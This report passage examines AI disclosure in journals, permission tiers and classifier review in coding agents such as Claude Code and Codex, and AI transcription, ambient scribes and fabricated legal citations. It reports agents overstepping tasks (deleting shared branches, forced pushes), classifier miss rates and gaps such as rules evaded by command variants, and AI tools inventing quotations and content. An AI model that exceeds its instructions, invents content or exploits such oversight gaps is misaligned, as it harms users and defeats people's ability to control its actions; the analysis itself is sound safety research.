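The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has compared detected and declared use at its journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a commercial detector on submissions from 2021 to 2024. In 2024 it flagged 23 per cent of abstracts and 10 per cent of methods sections. It flagged only 0.22 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes *Nature*'s report that fewer than 25 per cent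 of authors disclosed their use, although the publisher required it. If that figure refers to authors whose abstracts were flagged, fewer than 6 per cent of all submissions were both flagged and declared, which is close to the BMJ Group's rate.

| Quantity | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Researchers in *Nature*'s survey who had used AI to edit a paper | 28% |
| Detected | Abstracts submitted to AACR journals in 2024 | 23% |
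| Detected | Biomedical abstracts published in 2024 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | 31% |
| Declared | Papers submitted to BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

The first row counts people and the others count papers, so a researcher who had AI edit one paper out of ten adds as much to the survey figure as one who had it edit all ten. Many papers published in 2024 were written in 2023, when fewer authors used AI, so the third row probably understates use among papers submitted in 2024. These differences make the exact size of the gap uncertain but are unlikely to explain all of it.

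People also seem to overestimate how often they declare AI use, or to leave out much of that use when they answer surveys. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes the Springer Nature survey of about 1,000 researchers in which a third had never disclosed their AI use. But 70 per cent of respondents in medicine said they always disclosed it. If authors had used AI for half of the papers sent to medical journals, and 70 per cent of them disclosed it, about 35 per cent of submissions would carry a declaration. JAMA Network's highest figure is 6 per cent. The medical respondents may have been few or unusually careful, or they may disclose only what they regard as AI use and not count polishing.

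### Journals with and without a policy

*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

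The researchers used the mixture method to estimate how much AI text the abstracts contained. The amount grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.722).

This is weaker evidence against the policies than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all of the policies permit AI and require only a declaration, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that introduced one in December 2024 as having a policy even for papers it published in 2023. Monthly growth also varies so much that the test could miss a sizeable effect. In one subgroup, average growth was 0.077 with a policy and −0.020 without, but the difference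 was not statistically significant.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or 0.1 per cent. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. About two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 per cent of all the journals had one, so the policies may have made little difference to disclosure. That depends, though, on how the papers in the sample were spread across the journals.

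The 0.1 per cent figure is probably lower than the share of authors who declare AI use to journals. The researchers looked in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals collect declarations in a cover letter or online form, which readers never see. Authors also put declarations in unexpected places. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a set of interviews with editors of health education journals, one editor whose policy suggested the methods section had not yet seen a disclosure there.

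Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) led with another of the study's results, that only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI discloses it. He and Bu got this ratio by dividing their estimate of AI use for early 2025, which must have been about 17 per cent, by the disclosure rate of 0.43 per cent. The mixture method works only on groups, so they did not identify individual suspected papers. The ratio also rests on fewer than 20 disclosures among the 4,513 papers from 2025 in the sample, and it depends on the method of estimating AI use. With the 53 per cent that Holzwarth and colleagues found in biomedical abstracts for 2025, it would be more than 120 to one.

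### Why the gap is not a count of violations

When a journal doesn't require authors to disclose polishing, an estimate of how many papers had AI help and a count of declarations don't show how many authors broke the rule. Suppose researchers estimate that 600 of a journal's 1,000 papers had AI help, and 50 authors declare that AI drafted some of their text. If 500 of the 600 papers were only polished, AI drafted text in the other 100, and 50 authors broke the rule. If 200 were only polished, AI drafted text in 400, and 350 authors broke it. He and Bu acknowledge that they could not separate polishing from drafting, and Evanko and Di Natale could not separate generated, translated and edited text.

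A rule that bans all of these uses avoids this difficulty. The AACR prohibited generative AI in peer review in late 2023, so it did not matter whether a reviewer had used it to polish or to draft. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews, or 4.8 per cent. At the false alarm rate for older reviews, 0.03 per cent, only about two of those would be mistakes. Nearly all of the 348 were therefore probably violations, assuming the detector is as reliable on recent human writing. The ban seems to have worked briefly. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections fell by more than half in the quarter after it began, though the counts they give, 46 and 34, show a fall of about 26 per cent. Detections then began rising again.

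For authors, there are at least four explanations for the low rate of declarations.

Some authors declared nothing because their use of AI was exempt. This is probably an important explanation at journals that exempt polishing. It is a weaker one at JAMA Network, whose question covered AI used to create or edit a manuscript, and at the BMJ Group, where most declarations were about improving the writing. Many other authors must have had the same kind of help without declaring it.

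Others may fear that a declaration will count against them. Matsubara (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely explain how they will treat a disclosure, so authors may worry that editors will mark down a well-written paper once they know that AI helped. The AACR data give this fear some support, since papers with AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review. But editors may have rejected those papers because the research was weak, regardless of the AI use. He and Bu suggested stigma as one explanation but did not test it.

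Unclear categories are a third possible explanation for missing declarations, and the evidence for it is more direct because people describe their own confusion. Respondents to *Nature*'s survey were unsure what needed disclosure, the expert witnesses sorted similar uses differently, and Matsubara considered the line between editing a text and checking its grammar unclear. None of this shows how many missing declarations are due to confusion, and an author who is afraid to declare a use also has a reason to find the rule unclear.

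An experiment could separate fear from confusion as reasons for not declaring AI use. A publisher could randomly show some authors a promise that AI use will not affect the decision, and show others a list of examples that need a declaration. If the promise raised the declaration rate, fear was probably part of the problem, and if the examples raised it, confusion probably was. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, announced that every manuscript published in the medical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* must now include an explicit statement about AI, and also wrote that there should be "no 'penalty'" for using it. Because the journals made both changes together, it will be unclear which was responsible if declarations increase.

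The fourth explanation is that the person filling in the form does not know that AI was used. The BMJ Group's papers had nearly nine authors on average, and one of them answered for everybody. That author may not have asked whether a colleague ran the discussion section through a chatbot. If the assistance was ambient, the colleague may not know either. Bond Solon compared its 20 per cent with a KPMG figure of 65 per cent for British workers who "intentionally" use AI at work, and neither survey could count those who use it without noticing. Excess words may reflect such use, but researchers cannot use them to tell it apart from deliberate use. To measure it, they would need the software's record of what it suggested and what the writer accepted.

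## Usage records and a controlled test: permission tiers in coding agents

Companies that make coding agents have usage records of a kind that researchers lack for writing tools. Many agents stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to accept or refuse the proposed action, and the company can count the answers. An agent decides when to stop by sorting its actions into permission tiers, each of which is allowed, checked first or blocked.

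Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic and concern its own product, Claude Code. They are unusually detailed. Anthropic concluded from them that people should approve fewer actions one by one, but it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### How Claude Code sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Treatment in auto mode |
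|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening files, searching text, and anything the user has allowed in advance | Runs at once |
| Edits inside the project | Creating or changing files in the project's folder | Runs at once |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere | A classifier checks it first |

The classifier is the AI model that reviews actions in place of a person. In Manual mode, a person gets an approval prompt for most edits and most actions in the last row. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, such as those to copy a folder or start another program.

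The tiers classify actions by kind, as a proxy for their likely effect. Reading leaves files unchanged, and programmers can usually undo an edit because version control software keeps earlier versions. Anthropic makes exceptions where this reasoning fails. In auto mode, the classifier reviews changes to the folder that holds the version history and to most of Claude Code's own settings, even inside the project.

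### Boundaries and labels in other systems

Permissions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depend more on what an action can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits the files and networks that a command can reach. An approval policy determines when Codex has to ask a person before going further. These are three common combinations of the two.

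| Setting | Runs without asking | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| Auto | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder | Edits elsewhere and network access |
| Full access | Everything | Nothing |

Codex recommends the Auto setting for folders under version control and the read-only setting for other folders, where mistakes are harder to undo. Under Auto, it can run a shell command without user approval if the command stays inside the sandbox, while Claude Code's Manual mode would usually show a prompt for the same command. The sandbox is closer to an effect-based rule, but it doesn't distinguish between effects inside the folder. A script could delete a day's uncommitted work there, although Codex protects the stored version history.

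Agents also use tools made by other companies, such as calendars and databases. Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to these tools, lets a tool's maker attach four labels. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating an action is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. If a label is missing, the agent's software should assume the riskier answer.

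These labels are hints, and the standard doesn't stop a maker from labelling a tool "read-only" when it deletes files. Codex always requires approval before using a tool labelled destructive, even if the maker has also labelled it read-only. This rule doesn't catch a destructive tool that is labelled only as read-only.

Even accurate labels are limited because each describes only one tool. A tool that searches a person's email is correctly labeled "read-only" because it changes nothing. But if the agent can also post to a public website, it could leak what the search finds. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the session. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act address a similar problem by assessing connected steps together.

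### One command, many effects

The type of action is an especially poor guide to harm when one program can run any other. The Python interpreter, for instance, carries out whatever instructions a script contains, so permission to "run Python" covers almost anything the computer can do. Suppose the programmer from the earlier example, who was fixing a bug that charged customers twice, lets an agent take these four kinds of action.

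| Action | Routine case | Harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Run a Python script | Count the double charges | Refund every customer |
| Upload code | To the team's private store | To a public website |
| Delete a folder | Temporary files the agent made | The only copy of a colleague's work |
| Read a file | A list of error messages | A password the agent has no need for |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses an example of two uploads to explain why its classifier considers the destination. The uploads could involve the same code and almost the same command.

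Even a narrow rule about one type of action can miss some instances of it. Programmers using Git, a version control program, upload their work with the command "git push", and a company can require a person's approval for every command that begins with those words. But Anthropic warns that this rule misses commands with an extra option between "git" and "push", even though they also upload the work.

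Developers often want rules that no list of commands can express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English with the permission rules built into the software. An automated count found built-in equivalents for 16.6 per cent of the plain-English rules, and a manual check showed that this figure was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" has no equivalent, because the built-in patterns match commands and locations, not file contents.

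### What people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users accept 97 per cent of approval prompts, and suggested that many of them accept by reflex. The percentage alone cannot show this. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who judged each one perfectly would still accept 99.9 per cent.

Anthropic contrasted this with plans, which set out the steps of a task before the agent changes anything. Users reject 39 per cent of plans. People do seem to push back when they can judge a whole approach, but rejecting a plan is often an easy way to ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command may hold up work the user wants done.

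The permissions people leave in place are better evidence that they don't want to review each action. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users, in which case 48 per cent of users had a very broad rule, or only of users with a rule, in which case about 24 per cent of all users did.

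Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command starting with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

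A session with such a rule can still be in Manual mode, even though much of what the agent does may run without a prompt. A company that requires Manual mode so that people will approve commands may therefore get far less review than it expects.

Independent surveys suggest why people stop reviewing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference. A "don't ask again" button treats approval as a lasting preference.

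In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards would not reveal that a command had deleted data or exposed a password.

Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so the knowledge probably didn't cause the carelessness. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative of all developers. Still, the result offers little evidence that warning people about risks will make them read prompts.

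### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

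Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was supplying technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

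The study also examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from products that other companies and developers had built on Claude. About 80 per cent seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent to have a person involved, and 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. A Claude model made these judgements with limited context. Manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is probably too high.

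The model also scored autonomy and risk out of ten, and the two scores often differed. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Some of these actions may have been simulations, but the scores support the conceptual argument that an autonomy level does not measure danger.

Anthropic advised against laws that require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Usage records alone could not establish whether such laws would make agents safer, because they don't show how many dangerous actions people would have stopped.

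### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure that directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so accepting it caused no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

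The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements are enough to complete the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester accepted | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so they were a poor backup in this test.

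The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but these figures may overstate how much any one tester declined, because those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product. The conditions may have made people look worse than they are, because the testers had no customers or colleagues to protect and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The published results also leave out how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have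 scored 100 per cent.

Still, the setting can't easily explain so large a gap. Even if developers working on their own code stopped dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would stop 54 per cent of them, compared with the classifier's 89 per cent. The study is good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak safeguard, though it is a less reliable guide to how weak they are in a real workplace.

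A smaller experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, also found that human approval often failed. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Some participants instead wrote rules in advance about which consequences to prevent, and these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. An effect-based rule can therefore do worse than an approval prompt if the person writing the rule fails to foresee what the agent will do.

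### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of seven out of ten meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database.

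Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real work, unlike the experiment's, but the comparison is less reliable because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People who chose auto mode may have had safer projects, or may have avoided it for their riskiest work.

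The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the rate of serious harm among all sessions in each mode.

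### A classifier that considers impact and consent

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a fixed sequence of checks:

1. Rules that the user or company has written apply first. They can allow an action, block it or force a prompt.
2. Reading and edits inside the project then run, except for changes to protected files.
3. The classifier gives everything else a quick check, tuned to block when in doubt.
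4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier examines it again with more careful reasoning.
5. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, prompts return.

The classifier assesses the likely result of an action, whatever command produces it, and whether the user agreed to that result. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses what the script would do. One engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the engineer may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

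Some blocks are lifted if the user asks for the exact action. A forced push replaces part of a project's shared history, so the agent may do one only if the user specifically asks for it, and a request to "clean up the repo" is not enough. Other blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside service, apply whatever the user asks.

Consent affects the agent as well as the classifier. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether agents exceed their instructions on harmless tasks. Claude Code did so in none of the paired scenarios when the instructions included a statement of consent, and in 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed only that statement.

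In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of the overreaching ones, about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so they left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

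The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Adding the second check reduced needless blocks to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but let more overreaching actions through. Anthropic chose that balance because frequent false alarms would have brought back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

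In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed change as approval for a forced push, which the user had not mentioned. Lawyers had similar difficulty deciding how far AI's "influence" on a witness statement reaches.

The switch to auto mode as the default began on 14 August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, while sessions run from a script still started in Manual mode.

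Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and an AI reviewer makes the decisions a person used to make. Trębacz and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. At the coding company Cursor, about 7 per cent of chats that used an AI reviewer were interrupted at least once.

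### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

An example with 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, shows what the error rates could mean in practice. It assumes that a reviewer sees every action and that the dangerous ones are as hard to recognise as those in Anthropic's tests. The person refuses 3 per cent of all prompts, as in the usage records, and 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as in the experiment. The classifier makes errors at its March rates.

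| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run | Ordinary actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Person | 1.4 | 8.6 | 299 |
| Classifier | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

Many of the person's 299 refusals would not be mistakes, because people also refuse commands that are safe but unhelpful. Even so, the classifier stops about six times as many dangerous actions as the person does, and nobody has to answer 10,000 prompts. With the 89 per cent detection rate from the August experiment, the classifier would stop 8.9 dangerous actions.

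About 48 actions are blocked, and only one in six is dangerous. That share depends on how common dangerous actions are. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2 per cent of the blocks would be correct, and if 100 in 10,000 were dangerous, about two-thirds would be correct. A person could still review 48 blocked actions far more carefully than 10,000 prompts, but would never see the 1.7 dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

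A reviewer who stops more than 83 per cent of dangerous actions would do better than the classifier did in March. Anthropic accepts this, and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action. It offers the mode mainly to people who would otherwise turn the checks off. For them, the table shows the number of dangerous actions that get through falling from ten to 1.7.

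The comparison also assumes that people use agents equally often in both modes. If removing prompts led them to run more than about five times as many actions, more dangerous actions would run in total than under manual approval (5 × 1.7 = 8.5). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, but this doesn't measure the total amount of work. Anthropic also reports that, at companies that adopted auto mode, people using it submitted about 25 per cent more sets of code changes. If actions rose by a similar proportion, the classifier would keep most of its advantage.

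### What the classifier does not review

Auto mode still uses an action's type to decide whether it skips the classifier. Suppose that three of ten dangerous actions are edits inside the project, which skip it. The classifier then checks seven and stops about 5.8, compared with 8.3 if it checked all ten. A person in Manual mode would get prompts for the edits too. At the rates in the table, the classifier would stop more dangerous actions than the person unless over 80 per cent of the dangerous actions were of exempt types.

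That is reassuring about the comparison but not about the exempt edits. An agent could introduce a mistake into the refund code without triggering the classifier, and version control would help only once someone noticed. Careful code review can catch such a mistake, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, many developers reviewed the agent's code more carefully than its actions. The classifier therefore covers the part they are more likely to neglect.

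Permissions the user has already granted leave another gap. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as those for Python, but keeps narrow ones. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a destructive option its author did not foresee. Users can choose a stricter setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but each command then takes longer.

For the actions it does review, the classifier may lack the facts it needs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of those commands, which protects it from misleading text. As a result, it assumes that a code repository is private unless the address or something earlier in the conversation suggests otherwise. Whether an upload is routine or a leak may depend on whether the repository is private. An instruction such as "don't push yet" can also disappear when the software shortens a long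 conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

Some users add such rules or return to manual review for particular kinds of work. Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies that Anthropic had picked as successful customers. Their satisfaction with auto mode is therefore weak evidence of its safety, but the exceptions they make are informative. One goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Another does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages, because he dislikes having Claude act for him when he is communicating with another person. He would want to decide whether to send such a message even if a classifier found it harmless and consistent with the task.

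## Case reports: disputes over which side of the line a tool fell

Court opinions, official letters and interviews often show how a particular mistake reached a person who relied on it. Usage records seldom do, though they can show how often people approve an agent's actions. These sources are good evidence that a type of failure happens and how it happens. They can't establish how often it happens, because a case usually becomes public only after someone notices an error, and nobody keeps a matching count of the uses that went well.

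### Transcripts of conversations with families

Transcription is the standard example of administrative use, and the Civil Justice Council's February report exempted it even for trial witness statements. Many social workers now use AI transcription to record meetings with families. Companies design and market the software for administrative tasks such as note-taking, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

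The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, along with senior staff who bought or evaluated the software, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). The social workers had caught serious errors, which Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice* describes as ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts.

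At least one of those false reports appeared in a summary that the software had written, so a "transcription tool" can do more than transcribe. CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that commented on the study, noted that some social workers use the software to record and summarise a meeting, some record the meeting but write their own report, and some only dictate notes afterwards. A council that approves "AI transcription" may be approving all three uses, although the software selects what goes into a family's record only when it writes the summary.

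Plain transcription can also add content. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools use a language model to fill gaps left by silence or poor audio. This makes the text more plausible but also makes invented words more likely.

Lefley was also concerned that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. Suppose a council asks a family court to take a child into care, partly because a parent spoke of suicide. If the parent denies it two months after the interview, the court can no longer listen to the recording and has to choose between a written record and the parent's memory. Lefley pointed out that the missing audio could also help a parent who disputes an accurate record.

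Of these cases, the social workers' corrections come closest to showing the administrative category working as intended. People accept the software as a note-taker on the understanding that a professional will check the notes, and these social workers did check them and found errors. But the researchers could hear only about errors that someone had caught, so the interviews don't show what share goes unnoticed. In its summary of the study, CASCAIDr says there is "almost no systematic evidence" about how the tools affect the quality and fairness of decisions. It also lists benefits, including large time savings and better detail in some records.

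The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for AI errors they miss. Holding them responsible is fairer if they can replay the conversation. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress keeping the original audio when AI transcribes material for criminal cases. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on a standard for family courts. It would have to balance the value of the audio against the cost and privacy risk of storing so many sensitive conversations.

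### When a summary became administrative

Doctors use similar software, often called ambient scribes, to record consultations and write notes. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, at first treated summarising differently from plain transcription. Its April 2025 guidance said summarising software "likely would qualify as a medical device", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The supplier would then have to register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. That October, NHS England invited suppliers to join a registry of scribes and required them to hold Class I medical device status, according to a notice in the NHS's *Latest news*.

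The line moved on 29 July 2026. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) describes summarising a consultation as an "administrative task", as it does transcription. Neither makes a product a medical device if a clinician reviews the output and the maker does not intend the product to add suggestions of its own. The guidance gives nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device? |
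|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| The same summariser, advertised as guiding diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses, with a disclaimer | Yes |
| Saves the record and orders tests without review | Yes |

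The second and third products do the same thing but get different labels, because British law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which includes the maker's promotional claims. This is partly reasonable, since a doctor who reads that a summary "guides diagnosis" may trust it more. But it also means a company can take its scribe out of regulation by removing a sentence from its website. The MHRA limits this tactic by not accepting a disclaimer when a product's features or advertising suggest a medical purpose, as the fifth example shows.

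The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objected that AI scribes are "inference machines" because they judge what is important enough to include. Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "My chest gets tight on the stairs, but I've always had asthma," and the scribe writes, "Long-standing asthma with chest tightness." Everything in the summary came from the patient, so the scribe has suggested nothing new. But it has left out that the tightness comes with exertion, a detail that might have prompted a second doctor reading the summary to check the patient's heart.

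The doctor who held the consultation can restore the missing detail if they notice it is gone. Comparing the summary with the transcript would help in this case, but not if the detail never reached the transcript. BMJ's *AI scribes* reported experts' concern that the software discards sound it treats as inessential before transcribing the rest.

The July guidance removed less protection than it might seem. Under MHRA rules, a medical device needs certification by an outside body only from Class IIa upwards, so the Class I status that NHS England had required did not mean that an independent body had tested the summaries. The college's statement also describes risks but gives no example of a patient harmed by a summary. Its stronger point is that more of the blame will now fall on clinicians and hospitals if a summary leaves something out. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology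 products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to health service leaders, states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the output before anyone relies on it for care.

Clinicians may also find it hard to tell whether their scribe is legally an administrative tool or a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about scribes in British primary care, reports that clinicians who want to verify a product's regulatory status lack support. An update can also change that status, so NHS England tells organisations to review new functions in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. It also warns that a user's typed instruction can take a scribe beyond its intended purpose. The MHRA does not consider that such misuse automatically gives the product a new purpose. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis when a doctor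 asks for one might therefore still be an administrative tool in law, although the MHRA expects makers to design against such misuse.

### A brief that ChatGPT "enhanced"

Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer in Los Angeles, represented Sylvia Noland in an appeal over unpaid wages and commission. He told the court that he had written the first drafts of his briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI programs to check for errors. He had not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but the quoted words did not appear in them.

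Whether this use was administrative or substantive depends on which description you accept. "Enhanced" sounds like polishing, which many rules exempt. But in his written response, Mostafavi said he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds like research. The judges wrote that he had used the tools to draft the briefs. A lawyer who thought of the work as enhancement could sincerely have left it out of a declaration about drafting.

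The court held that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or any other source, so it did not have to choose among these descriptions. It ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000, sent the opinion to the state bar and published it as a warning, since no California court had yet addressed the problem. Mostafavi had asked to correct the briefs instead, and argued that he had not known AI could invent authorities. The court believed him but pointed out that reading the cases would have revealed the fabrications.

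This responsibility-based rule would have caught the problem whatever Mostafavi called his use of AI, though it still depends on someone checking. The opposing lawyers could have looked up every quotation, but they seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. For that reason, the court declined to make him pay sanctions to the other side. The judges had to search for the invented authorities themselves, in an appeal they called otherwise straightforward.

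### An expert's missing references

*Kohls v. Ellison* concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication, who had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft it. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), Hancock typed "[cite]" in several places as a reminder to add references later, and GPT-4o filled them in with invented ones. One was supposed to be a reference to one of Hancock's own articles.

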